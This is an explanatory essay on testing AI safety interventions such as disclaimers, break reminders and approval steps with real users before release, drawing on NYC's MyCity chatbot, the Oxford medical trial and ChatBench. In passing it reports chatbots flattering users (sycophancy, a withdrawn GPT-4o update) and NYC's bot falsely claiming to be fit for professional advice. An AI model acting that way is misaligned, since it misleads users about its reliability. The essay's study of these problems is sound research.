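# Testing safety interventions in AI interfaces with real users before release

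## Interventions, reliance and trust

A safety intervention in an AI tool is a change to its interface, wording or instructions that is meant to change how people use it. Developers add, and lawmakers sometimes require, warnings that an answer may be wrong, expressions of doubt, pauses, reminders to take a break, and steps where a person must approve an action before the software carries it out. Whether these interventions make people safer depends on how people respond to them. Researchers can measure those responses before release by giving some users the tool with the intervention and others the tool without it.

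As far as the public record shows, New York City changed the warning on a chatbot without testing the change with users first. The city launched the bot, built on Microsoft's AI service, in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The following March, two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that its answers would lead businesses to break the law. It said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas", as Fortune (2024) reported, but the city kept the bot online and rewrote the note on its page. The old note had said that the bot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the new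 one described the bot as a beta product and told readers to check its answers against the links provided and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. The bot continued to give wrong answers, and it contradicted the new note by telling a reporter that it was suitable for professional business advice.

A shop owner who sees the new note might follow the links and check the answer, skip the note, or stop using the chatbot altogether and lose its correct answers along with its wrong ones. In a caption under its screenshots of the new page, The Markup asked whether the public would notice the changes. Commissioner Fraser, whose office maintained the bot, told a council member that the city gathered data on the questions people asked, the accuracy of the answers, the number of people served and the areas of business involved, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection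 and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). None of the data the city is known to have collected could show whether people noticed the changes or acted on a wrong answer.

The city later made visitors accept the bot's limitations before they could use it. An audit by the New York City Comptroller (2025) found that the chatbot did not consistently give accurate or reliable information. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that a new administration had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

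### Where an intervention acts

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, sort measures for reducing overreliance by whether they change the model, the system around it or the user.

Some interventions change how the model writes. Language models tend to state errors as fluently and confidently as facts, and readers take an unhedged statement as a confident one. A developer can train the model to write "I'm not sure, maybe..." where it is likely to be wrong. Developers can also try to reduce flattery. Models often agree with whatever the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy, and training on human ratings can amplify this tendency. If a user shared a plan to leave a steady job, a less flattering model would list the plan's weak points before offering any praise.

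Interface changes alter what surrounds the model's text but not the text itself. New York's note was a disclaimer. Highlighting marks the words to which the model assigned a low probability, so that the reader knows where to look first. A delay withholds the answer for some seconds or until the user has entered their own. Researchers call steps like these cognitive forcing functions because they make people think before they accept advice. A break reminder interrupts a long session with a companion chatbot. An approval step makes an AI agent wait for the user's consent before it sends an email or deletes a file.

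Where an interface change is placed can determine whether users see it. Google has said that AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, will inform people when they should seek expert advice. According to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, the warning on medical answers appears only after the user clicks "Show more", and then beneath the additional advice, in smaller and lighter type. Pat Pataranutaporn, a professor at MIT, objected in remarks that MIT News reprinted, saying that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust" and lead users to engage more critically with what they read. His prediction may well be right, and a study could test it by showing some people the disclaimer above the advice, some below it and some not at all.

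Changes to the user consist of instruction and training, such as a short lesson on the errors a system tends to make or a game that teaches younger users how such systems work. Aviation Today (2000) described an earlier test of instruction, in which pilots flew a simulator from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the experimenters reminded the pilots that, besides the crew-alert system, five other indicators of an engine fire were available. They had also programmed the crew-alert system to announce a fire that did not exist, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. The reminder, which resembled New York's instruction to double-check, did not prevent the error even though the pilots were trained professionals.

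The categories overlap in practice because users encounter them all at once. In New York, the interface warned users not to rely on the bot for professional advice, but the model's own responses recommended doing so. Testing the warning on a mocked-up page without a working model would have missed this contradiction.

### Reliance and its failures

*Reliance* is the behavior of adopting an AI's output or delegating a task to it. *Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that the AI will help when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers can observe reliance, but they mostly measure trust by asking people about it. Both concepts come from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories, where engineers had noticed that people could rely on automation too much or too little.

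Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named those failures. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped. They also named *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard to its effect on the people who must work with it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

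Parasuraman and Riley found that disuse of automation commonly follows from false alarms, which often occur because designers overlook how rare the danger is. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, a detector that catches every fault but also misfires on 1% of healthy cases will produce about ten false alarms for each true one, and operators will learn to ignore it. A disclaimer beneath every chatbot answer has a similar weakness. If four in five answers are right, most of a reader's checks will find nothing wrong. If people respond to disclaimers as they do to alarms, they will learn to ignore them too.

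With AI advice, *overreliance* means following AI output when it is wrong or when doing so leads to a worse outcome. *Underreliance* means rejecting output that would have improved the outcome. *Appropriate reliance* means following the advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgment when it is wrong. An intervention should therefore make people better at telling right advice from wrong, which is different from making them more cautious.

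Some invented figures make the difference plain. Suppose that a city chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 of them rightly, and that without a warning its readers follow nine answers in ten whether right or wrong. The shop owner's possible reactions, spread over all readers, might then look like this:

| Readers' reaction to the warning | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) |
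|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 72 | 18 |
| They check answers against the links | 72 | 4 |
| They follow the chatbot less in general | 40 | 10 |

The warning stopped readers from relying on 8 wrong answers, but also on 32 right ones. A city that counted only the wrong answers would see a fall from 18 to 10 in the bottom row and call the warning a success. The trade might be worthwhile if a wrong answer leads to a lawsuit and a right one only saves a phone call, but the city can't judge that without measuring reliance on both right and wrong answers.

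Defining overreliance by outcome can count a sensible decision as overreliance. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, illustrates this with an example from Fok and Weld. A person who is right 60% of the time consults an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. She is unsure and follows the AI, but its answer turns out to be one of its rare errors. Judged by the outcome, she overrelied, even though the AI was much more likely to be right than she was. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. Most experiments still judge it by outcome, which is practical when the experimenter knows the right answers. Only rates over many decisions are informative in these experiments, because a single instance of overreliance is weak evidence about anyone's judgment.

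Much of what people ask a chatbot for, such as career advice or emotional support, has no correct answer to check against. For these requests, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring whether the user reached her goal and whether her well-being suffered. They also distinguish overreliance from overdependence, which means using AI more often than necessary and letting it replace one's own judgment and learning. A break reminder is aimed mainly at overdependence, so counting how often users accept wrong answers would be a poor way to test the reminder.

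### Why trust and reliance come apart

Developers cannot learn how a warning affects reliance just by asking users how much they trust the tool with and without it, because trust does not determine reliance.

Lee and See explain why that fails, using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances permit. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so other factors can affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on, or setting it up may take more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters. In a study they cite of a car navigation aid, the system's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were surer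 of their own knowledge, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. They also cite work in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but were then more likely to leave the automated aids unused.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may also distrust a system and still have to rely on it. This may have been true of the pilots in the simulator. Aviation Today suggested that self-doubt, rather than trust in the machine, could explain their actions, because a pilot who has not followed events closely may suspect that he has missed something before he suspects the software. His behaviour would look the same as that of a pilot who fully trusted the alert, but the two would need different remedies.

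Trust still matters. Lee and See describe a loop in which people seldom use a system they distrust, so they seldom see it work well and have little reason to trust it more. A warning that frightens people off in their first week could therefore affect their use long after they have forgotten its wording. Lee and See also use *calibration* for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust can be too high (overtrust) or too low (distrust), and a warning that lowers it improves calibration only if it was already too high.

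### What a controlled study adds

It is hard to guess whether an intervention will help or harm. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and classed the interventions' impact as positive in seven, negative in five and without explicit effect in six. Passi and colleagues, who work on responsible AI at Microsoft, warn that measures against overreliance can instead increase it, and they advise testing each one in the context where people will use it.

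Comparing how people used New York's bot in March 2024 and in April would not have shown whether the city's new warning worked. Over that period, the press exposed the bot, the city began changing the bot's answers, and curious readers came to try trick questions. Any of these could also have changed how people used it.

A controlled study removes the confusion by running both versions at once. The researchers might recruit several hundred small-business owners and give each of them the same questions about city rules, with answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong. A computer decides at random who sees the warning. This *random assignment* puts roughly equal numbers of cautious people, people with lawyers in the family and readers of The Markup in each group. It also tends to balance differences that nobody thought to ask about. The group that uses the same tool without the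 warning is the *control arm*, which shows what people would have done anyway. If the groups are large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for a difference between them, the researchers can attribute that difference to the warning.

Before they see any data, the researchers also write down which outcome they will use to judge the intervention. For this warning, it might be the share of wrong answers that participants follow, together with the share of right answers they follow. Clicks on the links, time spent reading, reported trust and final accuracy can all change by chance, and unless the outcome is chosen in advance, a team hoping for good news will be tempted to report whichever one improved.

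Different kinds of tests can establish different things about an intervention. Tests without users, such as benchmarks, expert reviews and language models simulating users, can show how often the AI errs and whether it expresses doubt in the right places, but they provide only a guess at what people will do in response. A short experiment, usually a single session, can show whether the intervention changes people's immediate decisions, and whether it makes them better at judging when to trust the AI or only more wary of it. Experiments that last days or weeks can show whether the effect persists once people are used to the intervention, and how well they manage without the AI afterwards.

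Researchers who observe deployed systems can study real users with real stakes, in numbers that no laboratory can match, and measure how common a pattern of use is. They can seldom identify its cause, because they have no control group. A company can create one with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users of a live product to one of two versions, but by then some of those users may already be acting on wrong answers.

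## Why benchmarks, expert judgment and simulated users cannot replace a test with people

A controlled study takes money and weeks of work, so developers have good reason to look for a substitute. They can score the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. They can also ask experts how users will react, or have a second language model play the user. In one medical trial, researchers ran two of these substitutes alongside a test with people, and the results show how poorly the substitutes can predict what happens with real users.

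### The Oxford medical trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) examines whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about their symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a health problem at home with some irrelevant details. They revised each scenario until all three agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that a person in each scenario should consider.

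The team recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies, and randomly assigned them to four arms. Three arms each used a chatbot running a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). Participants in the control arm used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each participant responded to at most two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the medical conditions behind that choice. The team collected 600 responses per arm.

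When the team gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. Access to a chatbot therefore did not help people decide where to seek care, and it made them worse at working out what might be wrong.

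The transcripts show two points at which the conversations went wrong. First, participants left out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely, the opening message was incomplete, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. Over the whole trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Second, participants could not tell which suggestions to keep. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and the conditions that participants finally listed were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7%. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

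A doctor would ask for the missing information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses, based on the referral letter and the patient's history, matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Exam questions don't require this questioning because their writers have already selected the findings and put them into words.

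Bean and colleagues checked whether such questions could have predicted their result. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Across models and scenarios, the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated.

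The researchers also reran the trial with simulated patients. GPT-4o received each scenario with instructions to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use lay language and invent no symptoms, and consulted the same three models in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, well above the human figures. Their scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. If the simulated scores had tracked the human scores one for one, the slope of the line relating them would have been 1. The slope was indistinguishable from zero for naming conditions with all three models, and between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action.

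The error was large enough to reverse the conclusion. Bean and colleagues report odds that imply fewer than half of the control group's responses named a relevant condition. A developer who compared that figure with the simulated patients' 60.7% would have concluded that the chatbots helped people identify relevant conditions.

The trial has limits. Participants were reading about symptoms, whereas someone with a real headache can answer a follow-up question from experience, though fear may also make their account less reliable. The team added the tests without people after registering its plan, so those comparisons deserve somewhat less weight than the main result. It collected its data in 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three that it tested. A model that asks better questions might well narrow the gap. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tested a short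 instruction intended to improve how models handle a patient's first message, including whether they ask key questions first. Such a test can show that the instruction changes what the model asks, but only a test with patients can show whether they answer usefully and then act on the advice.

### What a benchmark leaves out

The gap also appears outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people answer 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, with a chatbot's help. The questions covered mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgment. In the main study, 650 paid participants each answered three questions alone and nine with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. Half were assigned to try each of the nine questions themselves before consulting the chatbot, and the others could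 consult it immediately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o, and its last column covers the people who could consult the chatbot immediately.

| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People using GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 99 | 92 |
| High school mathematics | 41 | 85 | 70 |
| College mathematics | 28 | 73 | 52 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 97 | 84 |
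| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 |

A benchmark can overestimate or underestimate how well people will do with a model. In mathematics and physics, GPT-4o helped people a good deal, but they were still less accurate than the model alone. On the moral scenarios, Llama-3.1-8b scored 49% alone and people using it scored 72%, mostly because they could already answer such questions without it. A benchmark can also exaggerate the difference between two products. GPT-4o's average lead over Llama-3.1-8b was 25 points when the models worked alone, but 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who tried the question first.

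Chang and colleagues compared accuracy question by question and found that a model's accuracy when it answered alone correlated at about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. The correlation would have been around 0.9 if conversations with people were just reruns of the benchmark. Predictions based on both the model's score alone and people's score alone still correlated at only 0.55 to 0.63 with people's accuracy when they used the chatbot.

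Their transcripts suggest why. A benchmark represents a conversation in which the user passes on the question in full, gets an answer and accepts it, but only 34% of conversations went that way. Copying and pasting had been disabled, which probably lowered the figure. The researchers also examined more than 300 conversations in which the user got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of them. A main cause was that people had asked a related but different question, often leaving out a number or condition that the problem depended on.

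The model may also respond differently to users than it did in the benchmark. Researchers usually run benchmarks through an API, a connection for programmers, while the public uses a chat page with its own hidden instructions and filters. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 questions from two benchmarks on bias and safety to ChatGPT by both routes, with web search on and off, three times each. Accuracy differed by only two or three points between the routes, but switching on search lowered it by up to 8 points. ChatGPT's answers varied across the three runs on up to 21% of questions. It also refused some questions by one route and answered them by the other. Developers whose warning or refusal rule passes a test through the API therefore still need to test it in the product that the public will use.

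Many interventions change the interface around a model, which a benchmark of the model doesn't test. New York's rewritten note, for example, was on the page around the chatbot, so a benchmark would have given the chatbot the same score before and after the change.

In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from wrong answers to harms that build up over a conversation or a long period of use, such as emotional dependence, manipulation and overreliance. Most safety tests judge one response to one prompt. A companion chatbot's affectionate reply might look harmless in such a test, but the same kind of reply every evening for months could lead a lonely user to withdraw from friends. Such tests can also miss behaviour that appears later in a conversation. In an earlier study that Ibrahim and colleagues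 cite, models' expressions of selfhood, emotion and relationship appeared disproportionately in later turns.

They also object that standard tests assume one universal user, although people differ in expertise and emotional state, and models adjust their replies to the person they seem to be addressing. Their third objection, the most relevant to interventions, is that a test of outputs can identify manipulative language but cannot establish whether it changed someone's decision, which requires measuring the person.

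Once an experiment with people has shown that a pattern in a model's replies causes harm, developers can still use benchmarks to screen later models for that pattern automatically. The screening is only as good as the experiment behind it, and developers may need to run another experiment for a new kind of reply or a new group of users.

### Simulated users

Benchmarks contain no user, and adding a simulated one may not make them better at predicting how people will do. Chang and colleagues built a simulator by giving GPT-4o a question and telling it to chat with the model being tested until it had an answer. At first, the simulator's results correlated less with human accuracy than the models' plain scores on the same questions did (0.41 against 0.49 for GPT-4o, and 0.39 against 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8b). The simulator seldom reproduced human mistakes, so it greatly overestimated how well people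 would do.

The team then trained the simulator further on real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The correlations rose to 0.63 and 0.65, a real improvement, but for Llama-3.1-8b the correlation was barely higher than the plain score's. The test was also fairly easy, because it used new questions of the same kind and the same two chatbots. It did not measure whether the simulator could predict how people would respond to a changed interface, which a developer testing an intervention needs to know.

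Developers already use simulated users to score customer-service AI agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. The simulators made the agent's job easier. They often supplied the full name, email address and order number at once, where a person might begin by asking for help with a return. Nearly half of the messages from one GPT-4o simulator were polite by the researchers' word count, compared with 15% of people's. People also complained more when things went wrong, while simulators tended to try another approach.

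More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions based on their findings, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. The trial covered only 50 tasks, and better instructions may still work. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes a Google project on clothes shopping in which telling the simulator to quit if it got too annoyed did not make it realistic. It also points out that studies such as Zhou's compared simulators with people playing a role. Paid participants have a reason to finish the task, while real customers can leave, so simulators may differ even more from real customers.

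Simulators can also misrepresent some groups more than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's success with simulated shoppers and with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among Americans, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was also less accurate for the group that the agent served worse, with an average error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The researchers sorted tasks by difficulty using only five simulated runs of each, so tasks misplaced by chance would account for some of the error, but this affects both groups alike and does not explain the difference between them.

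Telling a simulator to play a particular kind of person does not reliably solve this. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports that simulators guided only by a prompt have difficulty keeping to their assigned goals and profiles.

None of these studies tested how a simulated user responds to a warning, but there is reason to expect that simulations would overstate how well warnings work. A person can overlook small grey type beneath an answer, whereas a simulator receives the warning as text along with everything else. If the simulator is unusually cooperative, it will probably comply. It also has no deadline and does not get bored when it has to click "approve" forty times in a day.

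Simulated users are still useful for piloting. A team could run a thousand simulated conversations to check that a break reminder appears when it should, that an approval step does not trap the user in a loop, and that a new instruction to express doubt has not made the model refuse ordinary questions. Ibrahim and colleagues also see a use for them in situations that would be dangerous to create with real participants, such as a conversation with a young person in crisis. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. A team testing an intervention could likewise discard the versions that plainly malfunction, then test the rest with people.

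### Expert judgment and the reminder that a chatbot is not human

Lawmakers usually depend on expert judgment because they have no product to experiment with. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, shows how hard such judgments can be. It applies to operators of companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, but not to bots used only for customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must display a clear notice that it is artificial. The operator must also tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI. By default, it must remind these users at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

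Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who had earlier studied emotional dependence among users of the companion app Replika, argued in 2026 that reminding people they are talking to software may fail or do harm. The case for reminders seems sound, since teenagers who remember that a chatbot is software should be less likely to grow attached to it or follow its bad advice. But Laestadius and Campos-Castillo point out that people who seek out a companion chatbot generally know what it is and grow attached to it anyway. Some confide in it because it is not a person who might judge them or gossip, so a reminder could encourage them to disclose more. And for someone who feels that nobody else listens, being told that the chatbot is not human could deepen the loneliness that led them to it.

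These objections are plausible, but they are also expert judgment. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo drew on research into how people relate to chatbots, not on a trial of California's three-hour reminder, and no trial appears to have settled the matter since. Both sides may be right about different users, since the reminder could help a teenager who has lost track of time but hurt one who is isolated.

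An experiment could find out. Because the law joins two messages, the researchers would need to separate them: one group would see only the suggestion to take a break, another only the statement that the chatbot is not human, a third both, and a control arm neither. Over some weeks the researchers would measure loneliness and time spent with the chatbot, and compare users who were isolated at the start with those who were not. They would have to begin with adults or with safeguards suited to minors. (The trials of companion chatbots that have run for weeks show that studies of this length are feasible.)

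Now that the law is in force, an operator cannot lawfully withhold the reminder from a control group of Californian minors, so research on the people it is meant to protect is largely limited to comparing different wordings or schedules. The reports that the law requires from July 2027 will not show what effect the reminder had, because they cover referrals to crisis services and procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts.

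### A precedent in medical devices

Medical device regulators faced a similar problem earlier. An infusion pump can deliver exactly the dose entered and still kill a patient if its screen leads a nurse to misplace the decimal point. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration explained how manufacturers should show that people can use a device safely before it goes on sale.

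A medical device manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Expert reviews and early trials with users then help to find and fix design problems. The expert reviews prepare for the next step, human factors validation, but do not replace it. In this validation, people who represent the intended users and do not work for the manufacturer carry out the critical tasks on the final design, in realistic conditions and without coaching. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group, so a device for both nurses and patients would need at least 30. Observers record mistakes and near misses, and afterwards ask participants what led to them.

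The guidance also recommends that manufacturers preferably design a hazard out or build in a safeguard, and use labels and training where those measures are not enough, because labels and training work only if people notice, remember and follow them. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator did so despite a reminder to check other indicators, which supports this concern about warnings.

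The principle applies to chatbots more easily than the procedure does. A test with fifteen people may be enough to reveal that nurses misread a display, but showing whether a warning reduces the share of wrong answers that people follow would take more participants and a control group. A pump also has a short list of critical tasks, whereas people ask a general chatbot about almost anything. Developers would have to choose a few uses in which a mistake is both likely and serious, such as deciding whether to call an ambulance, and test those. Similarly, Bean and colleagues recommend that developers and regulators in health care treat user testing as a foundation for judging these systems before any deployment.

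### Objections to testing before release

A company deciding whether to ship a warning can act on its test results without waiting for a journal to publish them. This matters because critics can fairly object that a study's model is obsolete by the time the study is published. Bean and colleagues collected their last response in October 2024 and published in February 2026, but collecting the data took less than eight weeks.

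Repeating a study for every new version would still be impractical. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in research on how much AI increases people's ability to cause harm. It proposes a statistical model that would use results from older systems to predict a new system's effect from its benchmark scores. Researchers would then run human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted effect crosses a danger threshold. This is a sensible way to limit the number of trials, provided that benchmark scores predict the outcome. They hardly did in the Oxford trial and did so only moderately in ChatBench, so a developer would have to show that the forecast works before relying on it.

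Findings about an intervention may also stay valid longer than findings about a model, because the people reading a warning change less from year to year than the software does, though this is a guess. But if a new model is wrong far less often, people may start to ignore a warning that used to work, as operators do when most alarms are false. A large change in the error rate is therefore a good reason to repeat the test.

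The more serious objection to testing is that it delays release. If a warning works, every week of testing leaves people without it, and if the tool itself is useful, they go without its help too. In ChatBench, people using the chatbot corrected more than half of the answers they had got wrong alone, and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

Whether an intervention should be tested before release depends on what it might do. New York had good reason to put up a stronger warning as soon as it knew that its chatbot was misstating the law, and it could have tested better wordings while that warning was showing. A reminder that might distress isolated teenagers should be tested first, because it is most likely to harm the people it is meant to protect. Testing need not be expensive. Paying the 1,298 participants in the Oxford trial £2.25 each cost about £2,900, excluding platform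 fees, staff and the doctors' time. A comparison of two warnings could be smaller and simpler.

Chat records collected after release are realistic and large in scale, but they don't show what users do after the conversation ends. If the participants in the Oxford trial had been real patients, the company's logs would have shown a model mentioning the right condition and a user signing off, but not whether the user went to hospital. Monitoring after release, which some developers may prefer to testing beforehand, also finds a problem only after users have encountered it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but the update had already reached users.

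Testing before release can miss rare harms. If an intervention seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,300 participants will most likely see no cases, and only large-scale monitoring could find the harm. Medical device makers must test with users before a product goes on sale, and afterwards they must report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused.

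## How to design a controlled experiment on an intervention

Suppose a company wants to add one line beneath every answer from its general-purpose chatbot: "Verify this answer before you act on it. It may be wrong." Before testing this notice, the company has to make about a dozen choices, some of which can change the result as much as the notice does.

### From the harm to the outcome

The company first has to define the harm it wants to prevent as something it can count, such as people losing money because they acted on the chatbot's wrong answer about refunds, tenancy deposits or benefit claims. "People trust the chatbot too much" is too vague to count. The notice should prevent these losses by making people check the answer before acting on it.

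*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) splits a user's response to an AI answer into skepticism (recognising that the answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance. A warning can fail at any of these points. A reader may doubt the answer but have no time to check it, or may open the right government page and misread it. Nearly all the studies the paper reviewed measured reliance, but few measured the doubt or checking that should come before it, so when a warning failed, the researchers often couldn't tell where.

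The company should record whether participants open a source, since checking is the behaviour it wants to change. But its primary outcome, by which it will judge the notice, should be the share of wrong answers that participants follow, because someone who opens a source and then follows the wrong answer still loses the money.

The experiment also needs a limit on how often the intervention may lead users to reject correct answers. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), showing people a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and a notice could easily do the same. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that overreliance is the worse failure in patient care, where caution is usually safer than confident error. That is less clear for a general chatbot, where a tenant who ignores correct advice about a deadline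 can lose a deposit.

Suppose the chatbot is right 80% of the time in ordinary use, and the notice makes users 10 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong answer and 5 points less likely to follow a right one. Out of every 100 answers, users then follow two fewer of the 20 wrong ones and four fewer of the 80 right ones. The notice is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as ignoring a right one. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, the same changes mean that users follow only 0.5 fewer wrong answers per 100 and nearly five fewer right ones, so following a wrong answer would have to do almost ten times as much harm. In this example, the company decides that it can accept a drop of up to 5 points in how often users follow right answers.

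### The comparison arms

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a similar disclaimer, which began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The control group saw no notice, so any difference between the groups could have come from the disclaimer's wording or from the presence of an extra line of text, which might slow readers down.

In the company's study, a third arm can separate the effect of the instruction to verify from the effect of showing any extra line. Participants in this arm see a line of the same length and font that is unrelated to accuracy, such as "You can find this answer again later in your list of chats." If both lines equally reduce how often participants follow wrong answers, the instruction to verify adds nothing. The release decision should still depend on comparing the notice with no notice, because users currently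 see none.

The company should also have about 100 people answer the questions without a chatbot. Their scores show how hard the questions are and whether any notice could have helped. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) recommends calculating two scores for an ideally rational participant. The first comes from always following the AI or always using one's own answer, whichever is better overall. The second comes from choosing between the two on each question, using the information available. If the scores are nearly equal, better judgment about when to follow the AI could barely improve participants' scores.

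Bo and colleagues' law-school reasoning questions left participants some room to outscore the advice. Participants got 36% right alone, and the advice was right half the time. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the participant or the advice had it would have scored 62%, which is 12 points above always following the advice. Only someone with hindsight could reach 62%, so the achievable gain was smaller than 12 points.

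Each participant should see only one version of the page. Showing everyone several versions and comparing each person's results across them takes fewer people. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave each participant two of nine interface designs, in separate blocks of 13 questions. Showing a person several versions is easier to defend for a delay, which is gone once the block ends, than for a warning, because a person who has read that the chatbot may be wrong will still know it when the notice disappears.

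### Questions, answers and errors

Participants can use a live model or read answers that the researchers have prepared. A live model allows the kind of muddled conversation seen in the Oxford medical trial, but its mistakes are unpredictable, and two participants may never face the same wrong answer. Buçinca and colleagues simulated an AI so that they could control the type and frequency of its errors. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also used simulated systems. Prepared answers are enough for a first test of the notice, since it acts on someone who already has an answer on the screen. They would not work for testing an instruction that makes the model ask more questions.

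The questions need answers that participants can check. To prevent cheating, Bo and colleagues chose tasks that a search engine couldn't solve: the reasoning questions and estimates of the number of beans in a jar. With such tasks, a notice to verify answers can only make people think again. The company should instead supply a set of official web pages inside the study and log which ones participants open. It can also write both right and wrong advice for every question, as Bo and colleagues did. Drawing each person's ten questions at random from a pool of 60 would then keep the wrong advice from clustering on the hardest questions and the result from depending on the quirks of one or two questions.

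A company that prepares the answers in advance also decides how many are wrong. Bo and colleagues showed right and wrong advice equally often, and Buçinca and colleagues' simulated AI was wrong a quarter of the time. A 50% error rate is far higher than that of current chatbots on everyday questions, but it saves a lot of time. At a 10% error rate, a participant would have to answer 50 questions to see five wrong answers, instead of 10.

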